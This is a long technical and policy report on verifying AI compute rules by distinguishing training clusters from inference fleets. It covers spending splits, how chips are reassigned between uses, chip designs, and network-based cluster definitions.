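# Telling training clusters from inference fleets in large operators' AI chip holdings

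## What separating training from inference means, and why a rule might depend on it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Companies make a model by training, which means repeatedly changing the weights to improve it. They then run the model with its weights fixed to produce text, images or actions, which is called inference. Both jobs run on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors with circuits for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The same chip can usually do either job.

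That overlap complicates regulating the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. An operator (the party that runs the chips) might have several hundred thousand identical accelerators, with some training its next model and the rest serving users. Must a rule about frontier training cover every chip, or could it apply fully to those used for training and only lightly to the rest? Existing laws don't settle this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that thresholds in the EU, US and British regimes apply to the computing that went into a model and don't address inference. Someone still has to check the hardware, which is used for both training and inference.

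### One training step and one inference request

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. In basic training, the model's task is to predict the next token. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of one training step. First, in the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers from first to last, producing a prediction at every position. The software scores those predictions against the real text. A backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed. If several copies of the model are training side by side, they next combine their gradients, which is called gradient synchronisation. Finally, a routine called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights,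 and the next step begins.

The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat that ratio as a physical constraint on anyone trying to hide training, since extra arithmetic uses extra energy.

Avesani and colleagues worked with a small model, about the size of GPT-2, with some 128 million weights. One chip could handle 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, so a batch of 524,288 tokens took 16 rounds of forward and backward passes. The gradients from those rounds were added up to make a single update of the weights. Large training runs repeat this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described such runs as using hundreds or thousands of chips. By early 2025, frontier development was approaching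 hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

An inference request is simpler than a training run and has two phases. During prefill, the system processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache. During decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, reading the cache at each step. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) explains that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode. The two phases suit different set-ups, and some operators give each its own pool of chips.

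Inference runs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that it has no backward pass or optimizer update, so the chips have no gradients to synchronise. Training also uses more memory, because the chips must hold gradients, optimizer records and intermediate results as well as weights. Avesani and colleagues put the total at often four to ten times the size of the model. But training includes a forward pass too, so a verifier (the party that checks the operator's claims) who finds a chip processing long sequences in parallel could be looking at either prefill or the forward pass that makes up a third of a training step.

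### Why copies in training exchange data

Large models don't fit on one chip. At two bytes per weight, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, and training needs more memory on top of that. Engineers therefore divide the work among chips, and how they divide it determines what data must travel over the interconnect, the links between chips.

Data parallelism runs several complete copies of the model on different text. Each copy may sit on one chip or, for a large model, on a group of chips. Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into consecutive blocks of layers, and each chip passes its results to the chip that holds the next block. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so that several chips compute parts of the same multiplication and then merge the results. Expert parallelism applies to "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of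 many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, and the system routes each token to the right ones and back. Big training runs usually combine several of these methods.

The three kinds of parallelism differ a good deal in how much traffic they create. In the GPT-2-sized example, spread over eight chips, a pipeline boundary carries about 50 megabytes forward and 50 back in each round. Tensor parallelism exchanges a block of that same size four times per layer, or roughly 2.4 gigabytes per round over twelve layers. Data parallelism has the least frequent exchange, only once per update, in which it sends one gradient per weight, or 256 megabytes. That amount grows in direct proportion to the model, reaching two terabytes per update for a trillion weights.

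The copies must exchange gradients because each has read different text and so computed different ones. If every copy applied only its own gradients, the copies would drift apart, and the operator would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one. Averaging the gradients keeps the copies identical and lets all of them learn from all the text, but they have to wait while they synchronise. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) illustrates this with a batch that takes four seconds to process and one more to synchronise, so communication takes up 20% of the training time. Operators therefore build training clusters, which are sets of accelerators networked tightly enough to work on one large run. Some methods synchronise less often, which matters a great deal for any rule that relies on networks.

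Copies that serve users don't need to be reconciled, because their weights don't change. A request handled by one copy also doesn't affect the others. Operators usually serve more people by adding identical copies that each handle requests independently, which *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls replication. An inference fleet, the accelerators an operator assigns to serving, therefore tends to consist of many separate groups. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that one provider handled 6.1 billion requests in a year for 9,174 different models across 875,921 serving instances, or about 7,000 requests per instance.

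*RPEG* (2026), which models the cost of training reasoning models, calculates communication time as the sum of tensor-parallel, pipeline-parallel and data-parallel terms. For inference, it sets the data-parallel term to zero and keeps the other two.

Inference can also require large data transfers between chips. Engineers at Meta (2025) reported that routing tokens to experts can make up 10–30% of the time a response takes. They also spread a single request over many machines when the prompt is very long. With 16 machines, the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 processed a million-token prompt in 77 seconds. When prefill and decode run in separate pools, the cached results have to move from one pool to the other. A verifier who took any fast link as a sign of training would therefore flag a lot of ordinary serving. A better sign is regular, model-sized exchanges among copies of the model,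 which serving doesn't need.

### Three things a verifier may want to know

"Is this a training cluster?" can mean three different things, and evidence that answers one of them may be useless for another.

A verifier may ask what the chips could do as they are now connected, what they are doing now, or what they did over the past three months.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) draw much the same distinction for large training runs in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An operator can show either that its hardware is incapable of such a run or that the hardware isn't doing one. Rahman and Tajdari focus on present activity. They argue that a registry of chips and their locations isn't enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing, which they reduce to whether a given GPU is training at the moment. Shavit's proposal concerns past use. Inspectors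 would examine a sample of chips to determine whether the owner carried out a forbidden run in recent months. Baker and colleagues also address past use, proposing that operators declare how they used their large clusters and that a verifier check that the declarations are accurate and omit no large use.

Each method of telling training from inference serves mainly one of these purposes. Network layout and caps on bandwidth (the rate at which data can cross a link) concern capability. Telemetry (the readings a chip reports about itself) and outside measurements of the chip's electrical current concern present activity. Scheduling records, the re-running of declared work, and workload attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what ran on it, concern history.

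The answers also stay valid for different lengths of time. A finding about capability holds until someone moves a cable, changes a switch setting, or finds a way to train over slower links. A finding about present activity holds only for the moment it is made, so the verifier has to keep checking. A finding about history lasts, but it arrives after the event, when the forbidden model may already exist and its weights may have been copied. Only a finding about capability lets a regulator leave an inference fleet unchecked for a while. The other two still require some oversight of every chip, so "lightly" then has to mean cheap, unobtrusive checks rather than no checks.

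### The case for targeted coverage, and the worry

Targeted coverage means applying a rule in full only to chips that could take part in frontier training as they are connected and used. Scher and Thiergart would have a verifier exclude as much hardware incapable of such training as possible, mainly to make checking cheaper and to spare people who contribute little risk. Targeting would also limit access to sensitive information. The more intrusive checks need access to code and weights, which would be among a government's most sensitive information in some of the futures Scher and Thiergart consider, and an inference fleet's records also contain users' prompts. A narrower rule would burden fewer parties as well. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a reporting system that would begin with only large training runs to avoid burdening smaller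 organisations. The brief also includes the split of computing between training and inference among the things verifiers could check now or soon.

If a rule exempts inference fleets, an operator could break it by moving chips from serving to training. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training could also let several exempt sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. By their account, some chips meant for inference are not limited enough to rule out training. The size of a worrying cluster also shrinks over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a threshold of 27,000 chips would have to drop to 1,000 within three years to cover the same level of ability. It proposes tracking down existing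 AI chips and monitoring every data centre capable of the dangerous training, rather than relying on targeted coverage.

Both positions rest on a judgement about where the danger comes from. Regulating inference lightly makes sense if the main risk is the creation of a more capable model. According to the same 2025 proposal, once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, controls must also cover inference and would be more invasive. Ansari stresses that models already gain ability after training when they use more computation on each answer or work with tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, since a model generates text in order to train on it.

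### Three kinds of operator

How much a method proves depends on who might try to defeat it. The think tank CNAS (2024) distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for security features on chips. A slightly different division is more useful for telling training from inference, because even a very powerful violator will normally want to hide the violation.

An honest operator wants to comply and to show that it has. Its records and the readings from its chips are good evidence, and the verifier mostly has to worry about mistakes, ambiguous cases and expense.

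An operator may also conceal training from its own regulator. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator owns the machines and controls all the software on them, including the software that reports the readings. A cloud customer hiding a training job from its provider is in a weaker position because, as Rahman and Tajdari note, the customer controls its own programs but not the host system or the hardware. However, the operator is subject to domestic law. The regulator can demand records and penalise false ones, and employees can report what they know.

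A state-backed operator has a government's help in deceiving foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart assume that such an operator has physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars for evasion. They want verification to multiply the resources needed for a violation by at least a hundred, for example by making a forbidden run take that much longer. A disguise that slows training by 20% might put off a company in a commercial race but would hardly matter to a state. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen are supported by existing commercial technology, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models. For checks built into hardware, the UN board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run, but they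 expect determined states to get around both on-chip and external devices until much more research is done. They see whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as the measures governments could start soonest.

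## How large operators divide their chips and move them between uses

Published figures don't establish that most accelerators serve users, although the argument for lighter rules on inference fleets is easiest to make if they do. At the AI labs with usable data, serving users took about half of compute spending or less in 2024 and 2025. Much of the rest went to experiments, and only a small part went to the large training runs that a rule would target.

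### What the labs spend on serving

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. The research group Epoch AI used press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures were $1.8 billion for inference, $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing. The last figure spread the cost over several years, so Epoch AI converted it to about $2 billion for 2024 alone. Inference therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total of roughly $6.8 billion.

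OpenAI spent most of the other three quarters on work other than final training runs, the ones that directly produced its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about $500 million, or 9.6% of spending on research and development (R&D) computing. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of R&D computing spending. The error margins are wide, and shares of spending differ somewhat from shares of computation performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

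On these figures, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but each run was concentrated in a short period. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s to 386,000 during 2024, so the run may have occupied between a fifth and a half of the fleet while it lasted.

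Epoch AI has also compiled figures for three other companies from press reports and stock-market filings. Serving makes up less than half of the total at each company.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference computing | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
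| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Anthropic row is the least reliable of the four. It is based on a projection from December 2025, and the inference figure comes from applying a reported 40% gross margin to $4.5 billion of revenue.

The share of OpenAI's computing used for inference rose in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the company's computing as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Cost figures give a similar split. The company-data firm Sacra reports inference costs of $8.4 billion, which is 52% of the $16.3 billion cloud bill given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

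Inference's share of OpenAI's computing spending might well fall again in 2026. Sacra gives projected inference costs of $14.1 billion for the year, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing. If both numbers hold, inference would drop to 28% of the total, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of computing costs. Anthropic's split for 2026 is unknown. Its prospectus reports compute and infrastructure as a single line, $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and Sacra notes that this includes spending beyond serving customers.

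OpenAI's figures leave out some inference because Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this could add computing power equal to up to about 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Including the full 25% would raise the 2025 inference share from about 50% to about 60%.

### Whose chips count

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so the operator that controls a job often doesn't own the building where it runs. Counting chips by user therefore gives very different totals from counting them by owner.

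Such counts usually use H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). The uncertainty is large, and DeepMind's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

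Together these five probably had less than half of the AI computing then in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google alone owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world total. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies using its Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with internal products such as recommender systems, which choose the videos and advertisements people see. At Meta, recommenders used about half of the chips, according to outside estimates from mid-2025.

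Recommender systems and cloud customers both use chips for training and inference, so these proportions don't show how much of Google's or Meta's fleet runs inference. They also complicate the division between training and inference that targeted coverage assumes. A large company may be using hundreds of thousands of chips to train advertising models that are far from the frontier. A rule would have to classify those chips, and they could be reassigned as easily as the chips that run a chatbot.

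### Why other estimates run from under half to 90%

The highest published estimate of inference's share is 80–90% of all AI energy use, from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's water institute. The report sets this beside the energy needed to train individual models, such as 50–70 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for GPT-4 and a projected 100 GWh for a model like GPT-5.

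A rough calculation with their numbers shows that inference's share of energy use depends heavily on whether experiments are counted. At 0.42 watt-hours per prompt and 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT would use about 383 GWh a year. That is 79% of the total if the only other use is one training run of 100 GWh. If the final run is only a tenth of R&D computing, as it was at OpenAI in 2024, R&D needs around 1,000 GWh and inference's share falls to 28%.

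Neither percentage is a sound estimate for OpenAI, because 383 GWh is far too low a figure for the electricity it uses to serve its models. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, which would use that much electricity in about eight days at full power. Estimates based on a typical text prompt leave out long reasoning, agents, video and the spare machines kept for busy hours.

Two market forecasts also put inference ahead of training. Hart (2026), in *AI Inference Consumes 80-90% Energy, Driving Industry Collaboration*, reports that the research firm Gartner expects spending of $23.3 billion on inference and $19 billion on training in 2026, which gives inference 55% of the total. That total is less than OpenAI alone plans to spend on computing that year, so Gartner must be measuring a fairly narrow market. Hart also cites the consultancy Deloitte, which expects inference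 to rise from about half of all AI computing in 2025 to two-thirds in 2026. A worldwide share like this would naturally be higher than a frontier lab's, since many businesses run models but never train one.

ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) forecasts nearly the opposite, with inference overtaking training only by 2033. It measures cloud capacity for external workloads in gigawatts, and its training category includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If that category also includes the labs' rented R&D machines, that would help explain the late date. The count presumably excludes a cloud company's own search and recommendation systems.

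Company accounts can also mislead, because R&D spending includes salaries and much else besides chips. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025 and $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue", the expense of delivering its products. Treating the first figure as training and the second as inference would put inference at 28% of the combined total.

Token counts wouldn't show how many chips serve users either, because the output of a given chip keeps improving, so token volumes can rise without any change in the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

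Writing a rule about chips requires data on chip-hours by operator and use, which no large operator publishes. The closest substitute is the labs' spending, which suggests that a tier of lighter rules for serving customers would have covered about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 and less of Anthropic's. R&D also includes inference, both to generate synthetic data and for part of reinforcement learning, so more chips run inference at any moment than serve customers.

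### Moving a server from a chatbot to a training run

Suppose an operator wants to take 1,000 eight-chip servers away from a chatbot. It first drains them, which means the load balancer, the program that spreads requests across servers, stops sending them new requests, and those in progress either finish or restart elsewhere. A short reply finishes in seconds, but an agent's task can take much longer. Moving that task may mean repeating the prefill on another server, because the key-value cache stays on the old one.

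The scheduler, which assigns machines to jobs, then shuts down the serving software, clears the chips' memory and marks the servers as free. (Its log of this change is potential evidence for a verifier.)

Next the servers load the training software and the run's saved state. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and optimizer records might total 10 terabytes or more. A storage system that delivers 100 gigabytes a second could supply 10 terabytes in under two minutes, while a slower one designed to distribute finished models might need hours.

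Before training begins, the operator tests the network, because one bad cable can hold up thousands of chips in synchronised training. In a chatbot fleet, it affects only its own group of servers. Test programs pass data among the servers and remove any that fail. The scheduler then assigns each server a part of the model and a part of the training text, and the first training step starts.

An operator can switch servers from inference to training without changing the hardware if the servers already share a suitable network. To switch them back, the operator reverses the steps, but must first save the state of the training run or lose the work done since the last save.

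### Reassignment in practice

The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) that it served users from all its nodes (servers) at busy times of day, then moved some to research and training each night. The overview doesn't show that the night-time jobs were large training runs. Over one 24-hour period, the serving fleet averaged 226.75 nodes and peaked at 278, each with eight H800 chips. The peak is 2,224 chips, slightly more than the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using to train V3, one of the two models it was serving.

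Researchers have published schedulers that automatically move servers between training and inference. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a company with separate training and inference clusters, where inference servers sat idle in quiet periods while training jobs queued. The scheduler lends whole idle servers to training and takes them back when traffic rises. It favours training jobs that can run on a changing number of servers, and it chooses which servers to return so as to interrupt few jobs. In tests that included simulations using production records, it cut average queuing time by a factor of 1.53 and completion time by 1.48. Those were ordinary company jobs, and losing servers at short notice would disrupt a single run on 100,000 chips far more.

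The largest cloud companies present flexibility as a selling point. On an earnings call in October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described building a "fungible fleet", or interchangeable capacity for every stage from a model's initial training to inference. Anthropic goes further in one respect, as it can move work between makes of chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that places the company's workloads across Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, at several cloud providers. Anthropic says this took years of heavy investment, so smaller operators may not be able to do it.

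A much bigger change of use, in the opposite direction, took place in 2026. xAI had built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models, but then agreed to rent the entire site, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. Techopedia quoted Tom Brown of Anthropic as saying that the company would be ramping up Claude inference on Colossus within days. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors it had enough capacity for its own training and inference as well as its obligations to customers.

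Colossus 1 is hard to classify for targeted coverage. Chips serving Claude there would count as part of an inference fleet in a register of current uses, but the site would count as a training cluster in a survey of what it can do, since a change of tenant doesn't by itself remove the network.

### What slows a move

Network layout is probably the biggest physical obstacle to moving chips from serving to training. An operator that built its serving fleet as many small groups, perhaps in different cities, could reassign every server to training and still have no cluster suited to one large run. It would have to install switches and cables or use training methods that tolerate slow links. This obstacle doesn't arise if the serving groups are in a hall already wired for training.

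Memory is less of an obstacle to training than it first seems, because the operator can spread a model over more chips. By Avesani and colleagues' ratio, training one copy of a two-terabyte, trillion-weight model needs 8 to 20 terabytes of memory. That takes at least 42 to 105 chips with 190 gigabytes each, while serving the model might take only eleven. The operator therefore has to regroup its servers for training, which makes the links between them important again.

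Storage can also slow a move from serving to training. A training cluster reads text continuously and regularly saves its state, while a serving site mostly loads a finished model and keeps it loaded. Without fast shared storage, a site would be slow to restart training after failures, which are frequent on large runs.

Contracts prevent some moves between uses. Epoch AI points out that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts a lab's model for its own cloud customers, the lab may not control the machines and so may be unable to use them for research. Such hosting made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025. This limit applies to the lab, not to the cloud company that runs the machines.

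For everyone else, the main deterrent to moving chips is lost business. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, according to Forlini. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 69 million chip-hours uses about $140 million of computing, which at that ratio would have supported about $290 million of sales. The actual loss could be higher, since only part of Anthropic's computing serves customers, but it is still small beside the company's $11.6 billion of revenue that quarter.

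### Chips built for inference

Product names are not a reliable way to tell training chips from inference chips. Most chips sold for inference can also train, so an operator can reassign them from one use to the other. Google introduced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in 2025 as a chip for the "age of inference", but it also offers Ironwood for large-scale training, and fast links let up to 9,216 of the chips work together. Hart lists AMD's MI400 chips among new products for inference buyers, but AMD designed that series for training and fine-tuning as well. Amazon's Trainium is named for training, but Anthropic's software uses it as one more place to run work.

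A few chip designs are hard to use for training. The first-generation chip from Groq, an American company, keeps the model in 230 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. It produces tokens quickly, but running a large model takes hundreds of chips. Training a trillion-weight model requires 8 to 20 terabytes of memory, so a single copy would need roughly 35,000 to 87,000 chips, and running several copies to speed up training would need more. The chips also lack mature training software. It could be written, but an operator with access to ordinary GPUs would probably have little reason to do so.

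Chips designed for a single phase of inference fall in between. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a processor for prefill. It has the arithmetic speed that training also needs, but uses cheaper, slower memory. The slower memory would make training less efficient, by an amount that also depends on the links between chips. A chip designed for decode has fast memory but less arithmetic speed, so it would do less training per chip-hour.

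Scher and Thiergart warn that some inference chips aren't limited enough to rule out training, and that warning therefore still applies. An exemption could reasonably cover a Groq-like fleet based on its hardware. For the chips that labs rent in the hundreds of thousands, an exemption would have to depend on how the operator connects and uses them.

### How many chips a frontier run needs

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Denain and Wu convert this to chip-hours by dividing the run's total FLOP by the number of FLOP one chip performs in an hour. They calculate that hourly figure by multiplying the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second by its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and then by 3,600 seconds.

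At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is 100,000 chips for 29 days. An operator with a million such chips would need a tenth of them for the run, which would use 0.8% of the fleet's chip-hours in a year.

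Frontier training runs have grown, and the largest with a known total is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Chips have also become faster. Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s in Epoch AI's conversion, or around 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Run (FLOP) | Chip and utilisation | Million chip-hours | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | H100, 40% | 69 | 29 |
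| 5 × 10^26 | H100, 40% | 347 | 145 |
| 5 × 10^26 | GB200, 40% | 139 | 58 |
| 5 × 10^26 | GB200, 20% | 278 | 116 |
| 5 × 10^27 | GB200, 40% | 1,389 | 579 |

Utilisation of 40% is somewhat high. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for ordinary training on H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China, and considerably less for reinforcement learning. Lower utilisation means less computing per chip, but 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double a chip's speed.

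The last row is a guess at where the frontier may now be. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run in late 2026 would be around ten times the size of Grok 4's. The trend isn't reliable for any single model, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Finishing a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take about 580,000 GB200s. That would be about a fifth of OpenAI's fleet if the fleet has quadrupled during 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years.

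In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI each had more than enough computing for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Completing such a run in 60 days at 40% utilisation takes the equivalent of 241,000 H100s, which was 14% of OpenAI's computing, 20% of Anthropic's and 39% of SpaceXAI's. The half of OpenAI's fleet that served users could have handled more than three such runs at once, if the network could support them.

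An operator might be able to train a model on its serving chips without turning users away. DeepSeek's average serving load was 18% below its peak. A million-chip serving fleet with the same daily pattern would have about 184,000 spare chips on average, or 4.4 million chip-hours a day. At the H100's speed and 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 16 days. A real run would take longer, because the number of spare chips would vary through the day and the job would have to stop repeatedly to save its work.

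## Defining a training cluster by its network

A rule aimed at training clusters needs a test for identifying them. The network is an obvious basis, since copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training but not when serving users. Cables and switches are also easier to inspect than software and take longer to change. The US government adopted a network-based definition in 2023 and later revoked it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a much stricter one. Both definitions are difficult to apply because operators now buy fast networks for serving too.

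### From the rack to the region

Suppliers usually quote link speeds between servers in gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and link speeds inside a server in gigabytes per second (GB/s). A byte is eight bits, so 400 Gbit/s equals 50 GB/s.

The fastest links join chips within a server or rack, and engineers call them the scale-up network. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that each chip in a server with eight H100s can send 450 GB/s to the others. Nvidia has doubled that speed with each generation while enlarging the group, so a GB200 rack joins 72 chips at 900 GB/s each. Some scale-up networks extend well beyond a rack. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which links 384 chips by optical fibre, and a 576-chip system that Nvidia has announced. The scale-up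 networks in Google's Ironwood pods are much larger.

A second network, called scale-out, joins servers and racks across a hall. Current network adapters reach 800 Gbit/s, or 100 GB/s, though several chips may share an adapter. Choi and colleagues take 50 GB/s per chip as the norm for H100 clusters, a ninth of the speed inside the server. Exchanges over this network also take longer to start. Measurements by Choi and colleagues imply a fixed delay of about 6 microseconds within a server and 27 between servers.

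The front-end network carries users' requests and replies, along with software, stored data and model weights. Text uses little of its capacity. Choi and colleagues cite a figure of more than 250 million tokens a second for all of OpenAI's serving. At four bytes per token, that is about 8 Gbit/s, which a single cable could carry. Message headers, images and video add substantially to this traffic, and servers have to load weights quickly, so operators commonly give each server 100 Gbit/s or more.

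Long-distance fibre connects buildings and regions. Its capacity depends on how much fibre the operator owns or leases, so there is no standard capacity per chip. Each kilometre adds about five microseconds of delay, or five milliseconds each way over 1,000 kilometres.

### What an inspector could count

Bisection bandwidth shows better than link speed alone whether thousands of chips can work together. It is the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of the chips, when the chips are divided to make that total as small as possible.

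An operator can connect 8,192 chips, each with one 400 Gbit/s link, using switches with 128 ports of that speed. In a common two-layer design, each lower switch (a "leaf") uses 64 ports for chips and 64 for links to the upper switches ("spines"), so the operator needs 128 leaves and 64 spines. Any half of the chips can then send to the other half at full speed, which gives a bisection bandwidth of 4,096 times 50 GB/s (400 Gbit/s), or about 205 TB/s.

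The operator could save money by buying only 16 spines. Each leaf would then have 64 links down to chips and 16 links up, a ratio of four to one. Engineers call this imbalance oversubscription. The bisection bandwidth would fall to 51 terabytes a second.

Four-to-one oversubscription would slow training without preventing it. If each copy of a trillion-weight model occupies 128 chips, every chip holds about 16 gigabytes of gradients, which it must combine with those of its counterparts in the other copies. In the ring method, which Xu and colleagues describe, each chip sends nearly twice that amount. The exchange takes 0.6 seconds at full speed, or 2.5 seconds if all the data must pass through the oversubscribed layer. The operator can reduce the delay by combining gradients within each rack first and sending only the results across the hall. An inspector who found this level of oversubscription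 would therefore have little reason to rule out training.

A complete lack of fast links between racks is better evidence and would be hard to fake. Joining 100,000 chips at 400 Gbit/s without oversubscription takes three layers of these switches, with roughly 3,900 switches and 300,000 links in total. Inspectors could check purchase records and network plans against the hall and trace a sample of cables. They would need the operator's own plans because, as Avesani and colleagues point out, published reports on leading models often omit the network layout. Central management software in many scale-up networks also keeps a map of the connections, but the operator controls that software, so inspectors would have to compare the map with the cables.

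The number of ports doesn't give the number of chips, because an operator can split one fast port into several slower ones and a single chip may connect through several ports. More seriously, a rule based on counting ordinary switches could miss some of the largest training systems in the world, including Google's TPU pods. Each chip in a pod links directly to its neighbours, and the optical switches between blocks of chips mostly hold fixed connections. Choi and colleagues class the design as switchless. Software can also change the paths through optical switches, so two pods that are separate during an inspection may be connected later.

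### Serving also needs fast links

Operators used to serve most large language models from a single server. Mixture-of-experts models changed that because all of their experts must be held in memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. By Xu and colleagues' formula, which treats 80% of a chip's memory as usable, storing it at two bytes per weight takes at least 39 of Nvidia's 180-gigabyte B200 chips. Compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces that to ten, but the operator also needs room for users' key-value caches. DeepSeek's smallest unit for running prefill on its V3 model was 32 chips.

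Chips that share a model in this way exchange a lot of data. Choi and colleagues cite a 96-chip deployment in which communication took up to 59% of the running time. Xu and colleagues calculate that routing tokens to experts across 64 chips needs 117–235 GB/s per chip, and that tensor parallelism during prefill needs 235–470 GB/s. Both ranges exceed what a hall network typically provides.

During decode the messages are small, and delay matters more than capacity. Xu and colleagues consider Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and two exchanges per layer. To produce a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and spend at most a tenth of that time communicating, the model must complete each exchange in 4 to 10 microseconds. The 27-microsecond delay between servers is too long for this. Serving therefore needs fast links within the rack at least as much as training does, and a test based on the fastest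 link in a hall would flag nearly every modern serving rack as training hardware.

A more useful difference is how far the fast network must extend. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take 145 copies of the model, each running on 128 H100s, for a total of 18,560 chips that all synchronise with one another. Meta reported using more than 16,000. Meta serves the same model on groups of 16 chips, so the 18,560 training chips could form 1,160 independent serving groups.

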